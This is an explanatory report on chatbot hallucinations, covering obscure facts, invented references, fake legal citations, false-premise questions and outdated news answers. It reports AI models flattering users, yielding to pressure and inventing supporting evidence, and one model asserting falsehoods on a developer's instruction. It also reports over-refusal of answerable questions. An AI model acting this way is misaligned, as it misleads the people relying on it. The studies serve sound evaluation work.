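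Chatbots often get local facts wrong because few documents mention them. The AA-Omniscience question about the Arkansas farm is an example. According to studies reviewed by Badhe and colleagues, models that do well on standard bar exam questions often invent answers about local statutes and lower courts' procedural rules. Models also accurately rank American holidays by popularity but do much worse with those of Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. However, a continent is too broad a category to predict errors. GPT-5's claims about rivers had more support for the Americas (62%) than for Europe (45%), while its claims about disasters had more support for Europe (74%) than for the Americas (66%).

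A subject's popularity is a poor predictor of whether chatbots will get some specialist details about it right. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested whether models could supply the right code from SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary that gives every medical concept a number. How often a concept appeared in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries barely correlated with how often models invented its code (−0.04, where 0 means no relationship). One likely reason is that people write the name of a common disease far more often than its code. A chatbot may therefore describe a condition well and still get its code wrong.

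### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model never learned the fact or failed to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested storage and recall separately for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article, two of them in reverse. For example, they might ask where Oasis played their first gig, then which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model had to get all four right more than half the time.

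GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to reliably recall a quarter to a third of them. Obscurity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed pages and could recall 84.6% of those it had stored. For the least-viewed pages, it had stored 94.5% and could recall 63.3% of those. When the model reasoned first, recall rose to about 96% for the most-viewed pages and 83% for the least-viewed. Across the models built to reason, reasoning first recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not otherwise recall.

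These results may be too favourable for the most obscure facts. Developers probably take particular care to include Wikipedia in training, but a model may never have stored a fact found only in a parish newsletter. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined cases where a model gave its wrong answer a probability of at least 95%. The beginning of the right answer typically ranked about sixth among the model's candidates for common trivia, but between 16th and 42nd for obscure subjects, where it was outside the top 100 over a third of the time. Asking again in such cases would rarely produce the right answer.

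### Larger and more cautious models

The pessimistic forecasts of 2022 have not held up well. For *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), Pan, Lu and colleagues collected 1,094 questions from web pages that developers' quality filters usually discard. Each question has at least two documented answers because sources disagree. Mother Teresa's birthday, for instance, appears as both 26 and 27 August 1910. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to give a documented answer, or added a wrong one, on only 2.2% of the questions. Within the Qwen 3.5 family, the failure rate fell from 81% for the 2-billion-parameter model to 8.5% for the 397-billion-parameter model.

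This test is easier than it sounds, because a model can give either date without failing, and the team kept only answers that an authoritative source such as Wikipedia also supported. Even the best of the 32 models gave every documented answer on only 52.4% of questions. Someone who asks about a disputed date may well get one answer without learning that the date is disputed.

Some models have also become more willing to abstain. GPT-4o declined fewer than 3% of the FactNet questions. In Giordano and Razniewski's test, which explicitly allowed empty lists, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people. Perhaps as a result, its claims were slightly more reliable for obscure subjects. The sources supported 69% of its claims about the least-documented subjects and 62% about the best-documented. DeepSeek V3.2 was less reliable for obscure subjects, as is usual, with 37% of its claims supported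 for the least-documented and 48% for the best-documented.

Invented subjects are a useful test of this caution, because models treat them much as they treat rare real ones, according to *PhantomBench* (2026). Giordano and Razniewski made up 100 subjects, such as the "Valdora Strait". GPT-5.4 stated facts about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 did so for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

More reasoning can make a model less cautious. At its lowest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.6 left 90 of the 500 real subjects blank and averaged 11 claims per subject. At its highest setting, it left only 15 blank and averaged 23 claims. The sources contradicted about 5% of its claims at both settings, so the longer answers contained roughly twice as many known errors.

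## References, quotations and what a named source says

A paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, cited an article called "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, in the *Journal of Software Engineering*. Xu, Qiu and colleagues searched the major databases for their paper *GhostCite* (2026) and found no such article. They suspected that a language model had made it up because the author names were generic and the title was plausible.

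References are easy to invent because their form is so regular. Authors, year, title, journal and page numbers come in much the same order every time, and a model trained on millions of examples can fill each slot with something typical of the field. But the details must also all belong to the same paper, and some of them follow no pattern. A paper's page numbers and DOI (digital object identifier, a code that links to one particular publication) can't be worked out from its subject. A model that has learned only the subject and the first author has to guess the rest.

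A chatbot may cite a work that doesn't exist, get the details of a real work wrong, or cite a real work for something that isn't in it. A wrong page number delays the reader by a few minutes, but an invented work leaves the claim without support. Misdescribed sources are probably the hardest to notice, because the citation details are correct and only someone who reads the source will find the mistake.

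### References on familiar and unfamiliar topics

In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in June 2025 to write six literature reviews with at least 20 references each. They chose three mental disorders that differ in how much research and public attention they get: depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder (a preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance). For each disorder, GPT-4o wrote a general review and a specialised one on digital treatments. The researchers looked up all 176 of GPT-4o's references.

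| Topic | References | Invented | Real, with errors | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 68 | 4 (6%) | 23 (34%) | 41 (60%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 60 | 17 (28%) | 17 (28%) | 26 (43%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 48 | 14 (29%) | 24 (50%) | 10 (21%) |

Of the 176 references, 99 (56%) were invented or wrong in some detail, so the abstract's "nearly two-thirds" is too high. Many of the errors in real references were small. The most frequent was in the DOI, while the author list was wrong in only 15% of them.

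The difference between topics fits the long-tail pattern. Over 100 clinical trials have tested digital treatments for depression, compared with about a dozen for binge eating disorder and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder. Narrowing the question had a less consistent effect. For binge eating disorder, GPT-4o invented 46% of the references in the specialised review and 17% in the general one, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). For body dysmorphic disorder, it invented a slightly smaller share in the specialised review, but that difference could be due to chance.

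*New sources of inaccuracy* cites a far lower rate from Volk and colleagues (2025), who found that only 0.6% of ChatGPT's references were hallucinated when the questions concerned scientific topics with a broad, established consensus. That figure seems to cover only invented references, so it is better compared with GPT-4o's 20% than with the 56%. Shao calls the evidence "episodic", but a lower rate on settled topics is plausible. Such topics tend to have a few standard works that appear in thousands of reference lists, and models reproduce these best. When Xu and colleagues repeated their requests, the same famous papers kept coming back, while the invented references mostly changed with each attempt.

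Newer models have not always invented fewer references. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short student papers on 42 broad subjects, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. Two years later, GPT-4o invented 20%, although its topics were more specialised.

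### Models answering from memory in 2026

The largest recent comparison of leading models is *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The team took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it without web search. They looked for each title in four indexes of published work. Across all 26 models, 55% of the replies named a paper that the team could not find, and only 15% were right in every detail checked. Small and old models did worse than average, but even the five models released in 2026 invented 35% of their references and got only 32% completely right.

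Three of the strongest models found real papers about equally often but described them with very different accuracy:

| Model | Replies naming a real paper with a working identifier | Of those, authors correct | Replies correct in every detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 79% | 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 68% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77% | 29% | 20% |

Errors were generally most common in author names. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal and the year were each right over 95% of the time, but the author list was right only 52% of the time. Typically the model gave the correct first author and made up the rest. This may be because other papers often cite a work by its first author alone, as in "Smith et al.", so the co-authors' names appear much less often in the training text.

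Claude Opus 4.8 invented references least often, in 10% of requests, largely because it declined 52% of them. When it did give a reference, it invented it 21% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and invented references in 13% of requests. Declining therefore prevented many errors by Opus 4.8, but the references it gave were no more reliable than Sonnet 4.5's. Of the other models, only Claude Haiku 4.5 declined more than 3% of the time.

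In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was itself an invention that had reached print, so there may have been no obvious real paper to name. (When the models invented a reference, they generally made up a new one and almost never reproduced the published invention.) On the other hand, Topaz and colleagues accepted any real paper without checking whether it supported the passage, so the results look better than they would if that support had been required.

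Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, tested the paid web versions of three chatbots with search turned off. On 10 March 2026 they asked each chatbot for ten references on each of ten topics in the intensive care of brain injuries and strokes, and told it not to make any up. DeepSeek-V3 invented 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. The shares with any inaccuracy, from an invented reference to a typing error, were 23%, 69% and 73% respectively.

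It also required exactly ten references from 2020 or later, and models find recent work especially hard to recall. Xu and colleagues collected over 330,000 references to computer science papers from 13 models. The share of references that were invented rose from 28% for those dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025. A model can't have learned about a paper published after its training ended, and a paper published just before then has had little time to be cited. Naser's *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) likewise found that all ten models tested did worse when asked for "recent and influential" works than for "seminal and foundational" ones.

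A model's rate of invented references varies a lot between tests. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest average rate in Xu's comparison, 14%, but its rate was 3% in computer vision and 53% in a miscellaneous category. In Naser's test, the same model's rate was 29%, partly because Naser counted doubtful matches as inventions. When Naser rechecked 75 references that had failed the test, eight turned out to be real.

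In over 3,000 replies, none of the ten models in Naser's study gave a formal reference unless asked for one. Much of the risk therefore arises when users ask for references, which fits Naboulsi's finding that requests for citations sharply increase invention. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* found that GPT-5 scored above the average senior trainee on an orthopaedic surgery exam, but a third of its references were invented or misrepresented, including those attached to correct answers.

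### What web search changes

A chatbot that searches can copy a reference from a real page instead of reconstructing it. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* tested several tools on four cardiology topics and found no invented references in lists of up to ten. When the researchers requested longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, or 17%. Nine of them were on a new and broad topic for which it had to find 22 articles, and all came after the eleventh item in a list. The tool probably ran out of suitable papers before it reached the requested number. Length alone may matter less, since Xu and colleagues found no consistent difference between requests for 10, 20 and 30 references.

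Search-backed answers usually cite web addresses, and chatbots invent some of those too. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tried to open every address that ten systems had cited. If an address failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to distinguish pages that had gone offline from addresses that had probably never existed. The archive is incomplete, so a few of the addresses with no archived copy may have been real.

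By this measure, between 3% and 13% of the addresses were invented. Two Claude models had the lowest rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro's "deep research" mode, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest. It cited an average of 113 addresses per question. OpenAI's equivalent mode invented only 3.5%, so a long report isn't necessarily unreliable. Rao and colleagues suspect that some systems blend parts of addresses they have retrieved into new ones, while others cite only pages they have visited, but they could not see inside the systems to confirm this.

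The ten systems all date from 2025 or earlier. In a second test with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, between 4% and 9% of links failed to open, including links to real pages that had gone offline. Giving these models a tool to check their links cut the failures to under 1%. The problem of invented links is therefore largely fixable, though a link that opens may still lead to a page that doesn't support the answer.

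Quotations should be relatively easy to trace because the exact words appear on the original page. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in its first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles and expressed doubt in only 15 replies. The study tested the tools as they were in early 2025, so its results are weak evidence about later versions.

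### Invented cases in court

Court filings offer the best public record of what happens when people rely on invented references. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up, as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, and the case, *Mata v. Avianca*, became the standard warning. Early Stanford studies found hallucinations in most of the models' replies to legal questions. According to *Hallucination Detector* (2026), hallucinations persisted even in commercial research tools that searched real case law and that their makers advertised as hallucination-free.

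Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, has kept a database of cases involving hallucinations in legal filings since April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases by late November 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and doesn't consider the problem major. Hicks notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, although some still involve lawyers.

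Charlotin's database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many fabrications go unnoticed or how many AI-assisted filings contain none. It lists decisions in which a court dealt with hallucinated material and, according to Charlotin's description in *AI Hallucination Cases*, does not track every fake citation in court filings. Coverage also depends on access to court records, which is best in the United States. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counted about 720 federal and 340 state cases there in June. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reports that a separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

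Courts' responses have varied, depending partly on how widespread the invented citations were and how the people responsible behaved. Legal databases have also had to respond, because a decision that discusses an invented case puts that case's name into the official record. Westlaw, a major research service, now places a notice at the top of such decisions warning that the unverified citations came from a party, not the court.

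Some court filings cite real cases for things those cases don't say. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which a lawyer used an AI tool to revise a brief and didn't check the citations. In January 2026 the other side pointed out that the brief contained made-up quotations and legal claims. The lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases in place. Brinsa reports that the court ordered the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500 personally. Finding these errors required reading the decisions, because a database search would only have confirmed that the cited cases existed.

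### Summaries of a named source

In April 2026 Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a research paper he had written with Kirsten Jack. Claude replied that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper describes workshops in Manchester and Bristol where people wrote poems about environmental change. The researchers analysed the poems to learn what the participants knew and thought about the subject. They did not measure memory, and the figure of 27% does not appear in the paper. Claude also dated the paper to 2019 instead of 2018.

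In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) says he could not have spotted the error from the summary alone if someone else had written the paper. The summary read like a confident abstract, and the precise figure made it seem checked. His account does not make clear whether Claude had access to the paper's text. If it did not, the error resembles an invented reference. Abstracts often report a percentage, and a benefit to memory would be a plausible finding in a summary of research on poetry.

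*Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* describes a test in which researchers turned web search off and asked three models for details of a published expert consensus, such as the percentage of experts who had endorsed a particular item. GPT-5.2 answered seven questions with confident numbers, one of which was correct. It gave the same figure for an item that the researchers had made up, which suggests that the figure was a default guess. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined to answer the questions about individual items.

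A chatbot that has the source text doesn't need to guess, but its summary may still be unfaithful. Illingworth says that chatbots have almost stopped giving him invented references, and that the usual problem now is a summary that exaggerates a real source's findings. For example, a study may report that a treatment helped the patients in one trial, and the summary may say that the treatment works, which turns a result about one group into a claim about everyone.

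Illingworth cites a 2025 study that compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. Most of the models made broader claims than the texts did. The study also included expert summaries of 100 medical articles, and summaries of those articles by three of the models were nearly five times as likely as the experts' to contain broad generalisations. Newer models generally did worse than older ones, though Claude models stayed close to the texts. On recalled facts, by contrast, newer models have mostly improved. One possible reason for the broad claims is that people who rate replies prefer a clear general statement to a qualified one, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

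Chatbots can exaggerate research findings as well as invent sources and misreport data. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, a GPT model and a Gemini model drafted updates to guidelines for treating a rare blood cancer. Both described modest effects as "practice-changing", and Gemini often presented early trial results as if they justified a new standard treatment. The GPT draft cited 12 studies that did not exist and took the wrong data from real studies in 15 places. Gemini correctly stated 20 of the 23 specific trial results in its draft, and GPT correctly stated 16 of 26.

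## Questions that assume something false

The film *Good Will Hunting* has no scene that mentions Hitler. *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, the Rochester Institute of Technology's summary of a study by its researchers, says that ChatGPT will most likely answer no if asked whether there is one. But when the researchers chatted with GPT about the film and then asked "what about the scene with the Hitler reference?", it made up a believable scene.

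The second question assumes that the scene exists. In the text that models learn from, people who ask about a particular scene have usually watched it, and the reply usually describes it. A model that follows this pattern will describe the scene, much as it gives a date after "Adam Kalai was born on". To answer correctly, it has to say that the scene doesn't exist.

People often ask questions that assume something false. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used questions posted on Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, and about a quarter of them rested on a false assumption. The models tested answered those questions as fluently as the rest.

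### Inventions, false claims and misconceptions

Some questions are about something that doesn't exist, such as the "Valdora Strait" that Giordano and Razniewski made up. In these cases, the model's main clue to the false assumption is the unfamiliar name.

Other questions attach a false claim to something real, as with the Hitler scene. The model may have stored facts that contradict the claim, but the familiar name can keep it from declining to answer, as Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

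A popular misconception can cause an error even when the question is neutral, because the training text contains the false belief. A model asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot may reply that you will get arthritis, because many people have written that. TruthfulQA, a test that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021, has 817 questions of this kind. The best model they tested answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse, probably because they had learned the misconceptions better.

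Newer models seem to do much better. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 300 false claims across 21 subjects. When a claim appeared on its own, the models corrected it 80% to 99% of the time. Comparing this result with the one from TruthfulQA gives only a rough idea of the progress, because the two tests used different claims and newer models may have been trained on TruthfulQA's questions.

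### An audit of Apple's on-device model

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, August 2026) reports an audit of the language model that Apple builds into its devices and makes available to app developers. The audit used 110 questions with a false premise, such as a question about a property of something that doesn't exist, and 150 ordinary questions that the model should answer.

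The model invented answers to 69.1% of the false-premise questions, with a self-rated confidence of at least 80 out of 100, and declined or challenged the other 30.9%. It wrongly declined only one of the 150 ordinary questions (0.7%). It therefore distinguished some false premises from sound ones, but was strongly biased towards answering.

| Model | Confident invented answers to false-premise questions |
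|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | 69.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.7% |
| Ministral 3B | 7.3% |

All four are small models, with about three or four billion parameters, so these rates are weak evidence about the far larger models behind the leading chatbots. Because the four are similar in size, size doesn't explain the differences between them. Part of the gap may come from the set-up, because Apple's model ran on a laptop and had to answer in a fixed format, while the others ran on a hosted service. The automatic grading looked for set phrases, so it could miss an unusually worded objection.

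### Leading models in 2026

Anthropic tests each false premise with a direct question ("Does X exist?") and an indirect one ("How is X usually applied?"). A model passes only if it rejects the premise both times. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reproduces the company's figures for April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview passed on 80.0% of the premises, Claude Opus 4.6 on 76.0% and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 on 56.7%. By June, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score, followed by Claude Mythos 5. A model may reject a premise when asked about it directly but accept it when asked indirectly, so neutral wording can help.

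Companies' chatbots differ widely in how often they reject such questions. Arena, a site that compares AI models, describes Peter Gostev's BullshitBench, a test of 100 questions that combine real technical terms in meaningless ways. Three AI judges decide whether each reply clearly rejects the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 91% of the time, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 78%, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro 48%, and DeepSeek V3.2 13%. Google's newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower than its predecessor, at 37%. The judges agreed only about 80% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of them, but neither problem could explain differences this large.

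For several model families, turning on extended reasoning made the results worse. Arena suggests that training rewards models for solving whatever problem they are given, so they use the extra reasoning to construct an answer.

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026), by contrast, found a modest benefit from reasoning. In tests of models from 2025 on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. Reasoning also made the models more decisive, so their wrong answers sounded more confident. Reasoning may help more with these claims than with meaningless questions because a model can recall evidence about a factual claim.

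Chatbots are especially likely to leave a false claim uncorrected when the user asks them to write something. Chen and colleagues first tested each claim on its own, then put it inside a routine request with some background, a description of the output and an instruction that discouraged extra commentary.

| Model | Claims corrected on their own | Claims corrected within a task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% |
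| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% |

The second column probably overstates the risk in a single request. The team tried up to ten versions of each task and seems to have counted a claim as accepted if any version succeeded. The instruction against commentary also discouraged the models from correcting the claims. Even so, most models accepted claims they had just shown they could correct.

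To find out why, Chen and colleagues examined a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B. Its internal measure of surprise at the false words was much the same whether or not it corrected them (a correlation of 0.96). But early in processing, its attention to the false claim was only about 60% as strong when the claim was part of a task. They conclude that the model detects the error but the task pushes it towards compliance. The similar surprise is weak evidence for this, since the same words would tend to be about equally surprising in both settings. The model's correction of these claims when they appeared alone is stronger evidence.

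### Agreement under pressure

A user who repeats a mistake can make a chatbot more likely to accept it. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy "sycophancy". Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, the study behind the *Good Will Hunting* example, tested five chatbots with a method they call HAUNT. It has three steps:

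1. The model writes two true and two false statements about each of 1,000 popular films and 1,000 novels.
2. It then sees the statements without their labels and marks each one true, false or "I don't know".
3. In a new conversation, a user describes the model's own two false statements as favourite scenes.

In a separate experiment on the films, the user asked about "the scene with the Hitler reference" and then insisted that the scene contained an explicit reference.

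| Model | Film statements judged correctly | Own false film scenes accepted | Hitler scene confirmed after one nudge | After two nudges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 94.8% | very few | 7.8% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92.7% | 13.3% | 46.1% | 67.9% |
| Grok 4 | 91.7% | 11.2% | 34.1% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.9% | 58.7% | 50.0% | 55.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 90.6% | 64.6% | 58.5% | 77.3% |

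(The first column covers statements written by all five models and leaves out "I don't know" replies.)

Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek were about equally good at judging the statements, but Gemini and DeepSeek accepted false scenes they had made up more than five times as often as Grok did. A factual quiz would not have shown this difference. Gemini and DeepSeek also tended to praise the user's choice. DeepSeek made up a character's failed escape in *The Shawshank Redemption*, then called it an underrated moment.

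GPT-5 rejected most of its own false scenes but confirmed the Hitler scene in nearly half of the films. A passing mention of Hitler rarely contradicts the plot, so the model may have had little to check it against. Some of the confirmations were correct, as about 12% of the films do mention him. In the third step, some statements that the model had labelled false may also have been true, because the method has no independent answer key. All five models date from 2025, and newer versions were not always more resistant than older ones from the same company.

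Firmer wording also makes chatbots less likely to challenge a false claim. Sathyanathan and colleagues worded each claim in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim with evidence. When the wording was firmest, models with reasoning turned on failed to challenge 37% to 70% of false claims. The team also read 240 replies in which two open models had supported a false claim. About 12% contained invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for a piece of writing.

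Anthropic has also tested whether its models reach the right answer to a science or mathematics problem when the user proposes a wrong one, as a pupil might with an AI tutor. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview did better than all the Opus models, although Opus 4.8 had been the best at rejecting false premises from memory. Progress has been uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When a developer's instructions told it to assert something false, it complied more often if it judged the claim fairly harmless.

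### One invented detail in a medical case

A false premise can also be a single detail in a long description. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 medical cases and planted one invented test, sign or illness in each. Examples include a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called the "cardiac spiral sign" (HealthDay, *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*). The researchers counted a reply as a hallucination if it elaborated on the invented detail.

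The six models accepted the false information in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Adding a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six, the rate fell from 53% to 23%. Lowering the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's choice of words less random, did not significantly lower the rate.

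Even with the caution, GPT-4o elaborated on the invented detail in nearly one case in four. Respan, which sells AI monitoring software, describes a 2026 follow-up study in which GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o when neither was given the caution, at 65% against 53%. Neither model is current, but the comparison shows that a more capable model isn't necessarily more sceptical of what a user tells it.

### Claims credited to a respected source

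Attributing a false claim to a source can make a chatbot more likely to accept it. In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) built a set of 82,000 false claims and presented each one with and without an invented attribution. One version credits experts at PopCulture.com with the claim that the Backstreet Boys formed in 1998 (they formed in 1993). Some attributions suited the subject, while others were chosen at random.

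| Model | Hallucinated replies, no source | With a random source | With a suitable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 24.0% | 63.6% | 61.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.6% | 53.3% | 45.8% |
| Falcon 7B | 62.5% | 77.9% | 70.8% |

One likely reason chatbots agree with false claims attributed to an authority is that in the training text, a phrase such as "researchers from *The Lancet* found" usually comes before something true, and the text after it seldom disputes the claim. This makes agreement a more likely continuation. A specialist's opinion is also a good reason to reconsider an answer, but a chatbot without web search can't check whether the specialist ever gave it.

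Suitable sources did not mislead the models more than random ones did, which suggests that trust in the source is not the whole explanation. The grading may partly explain this result. The AI grader, which was right about 75% of the time on a separate test, sometimes marked a reply as hallucinated because the source in it was implausible, which would inflate the figures for random sources. The models tested are also small or old.

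*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, a study from October 2026, isolates the effect of authority better. It gave five current models the same wrong diagnosis both as a plain suggestion and with a specialist's endorsement. The endorsement multiplied the odds of sycophancy by 2.92. A model that accepted half of the plain suggestions, for example, would accept about three-quarters of the endorsed ones. With the endorsement, the models' accuracy fell to 35.5%, about 41 points below their stated confidence.

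A professional tone alone may be enough to make a chatbot accept a false claim. In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the researcher Eyal Klang warns that a model can repeat a made-up recommendation from a hospital discharge note as if it were standard care. In his team's tests, how a claim was written mattered more than whether it was correct.

### Challenging too much

A chatbot that disputed every question would avoid all these errors and get a perfect score on BullshitBench, because none of the test's questions makes sense. A test also needs sound questions, preferably similar to the ones with false assumptions, to measure how often a chatbot wrongly disputes a question.

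*MultiGlobeQA* (2026), a test of geographical reasoning, includes answerable questions that share a template with false-premise ones. Qwen 3.5 27B declined 13.6% of these answerable questions, compared with 1.9% overall. A test's average refusal rate can therefore hide how often a model declines answerable questions that resemble false-premise ones.

Having the model check the premise first is not very reliable, at least with the models tested in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*. When asked whether the Reddit questions were sound, Qwen 2.5 7B gave an average score of 0.93 to the sound ones and 0.84 to those with a false premise. Across the models, the AUROC for this check ranged from 0.43 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance.

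Suppose a slightly better check flags 60% of questions with false premises and 30% of sound questions. If a quarter of 1,000 questions had a false premise, it would flag 150 correctly and 225 wrongly. If only 5% did, it would flag 30 correctly and 285 wrongly.

Pandey and colleagues tried a different remedy on Apple's model. They asked each question five times and withheld the answer if the replies disagreed too much. On 76 false-premise questions, this cut the rate of confidently invented answers from 75.0% to 2.6%. On ordinary factual questions, accuracy rose from 42.7% to 82.8%, but only because the system answered just 28.2% of them.

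Extra reasoning led to a similar trade-off in one of the models that Sathyanathan and colleagues tested. It raised Qwen 3 8B's accuracy on false claims from 54.7% to 67.2% but lowered its accuracy on true ones from 76.8% to 69.8%. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning improved accuracy on both, from 71.6% to 73.2% on false claims and from 70.4% to 82.8% on true ones.

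## News and facts that change

A chatbot can give an answer about the news that was once true but no longer is. Pope Francis died in April 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him in May. When journalists later asked who the pope was, ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Gemini still named Francis, according to TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong*. Copilot gave the correct date of Francis's death but still described him as the current pope.

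Tax rates, laws and the state of a war can also change after a model has learned about them. AA-Omniscience barely tests such facts, so most of the evidence comes from broadcasters, fact-checkers and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites.

### How the question about the pope goes wrong

A model's training text ends at a certain date, called its cutoff. Developers usually release the model some months later, and people may use it for a year or more after that. A model with a cutoff in early 2025 has learned from 12 years of text in which Francis is the pope. Without web search, it will therefore most likely complete "The current pope is" with "Francis", in the same assured tone it uses for facts that never change.

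To avoid naming a former pope as the current one, the model would need today's date and would have to take into account that popes change. "As of early 2025, the pope was Francis" would be accurate, but chatbots often leave out the date.

A slightly later training cutoff may not prevent this error. The training data of a model with a cutoff in the summer of 2025 would include a few months of articles about Pope Leo and 12 years of articles about Pope Francis. If the model ignores the dates, it is likely to name Francis because that association is stronger, much as in Hu and colleagues' account of the two similar scientists. This may also be why one chatbot, in an example reported by the German broadcaster DW, named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken over. Another named Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had replaced him.

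Web search should solve this problem, but only if the chatbot uses it. BMJ Future Health (2026) quotes researchers who warn that chatbots do not access real-time data by default. A model that already has a likely answer may not search for a newer one. If it searches, it may retrieve old articles that describe Francis as the current pope, and it then has to compare their dates with those of newer pages.

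Copilot's reply seems to mix the two routes. The date of Francis's death must have come from recent text, while the claim that he was still pope matches older text. This explanation is a plausible guess, since nobody has traced how Copilot produced the reply.

### Old pages, jokes and planted stories

When someone asked Copilot whether to worry about bird flu, it replied that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Its source was a BBC article nearly 20 years old, according to *Fake (AI) News*, a post on the blog Status-Q. The article may have been accurate when the BBC published it. Deborah Turness, then head of BBC News, complained in Press Gazette that chatbots do not distinguish between current and archive material.

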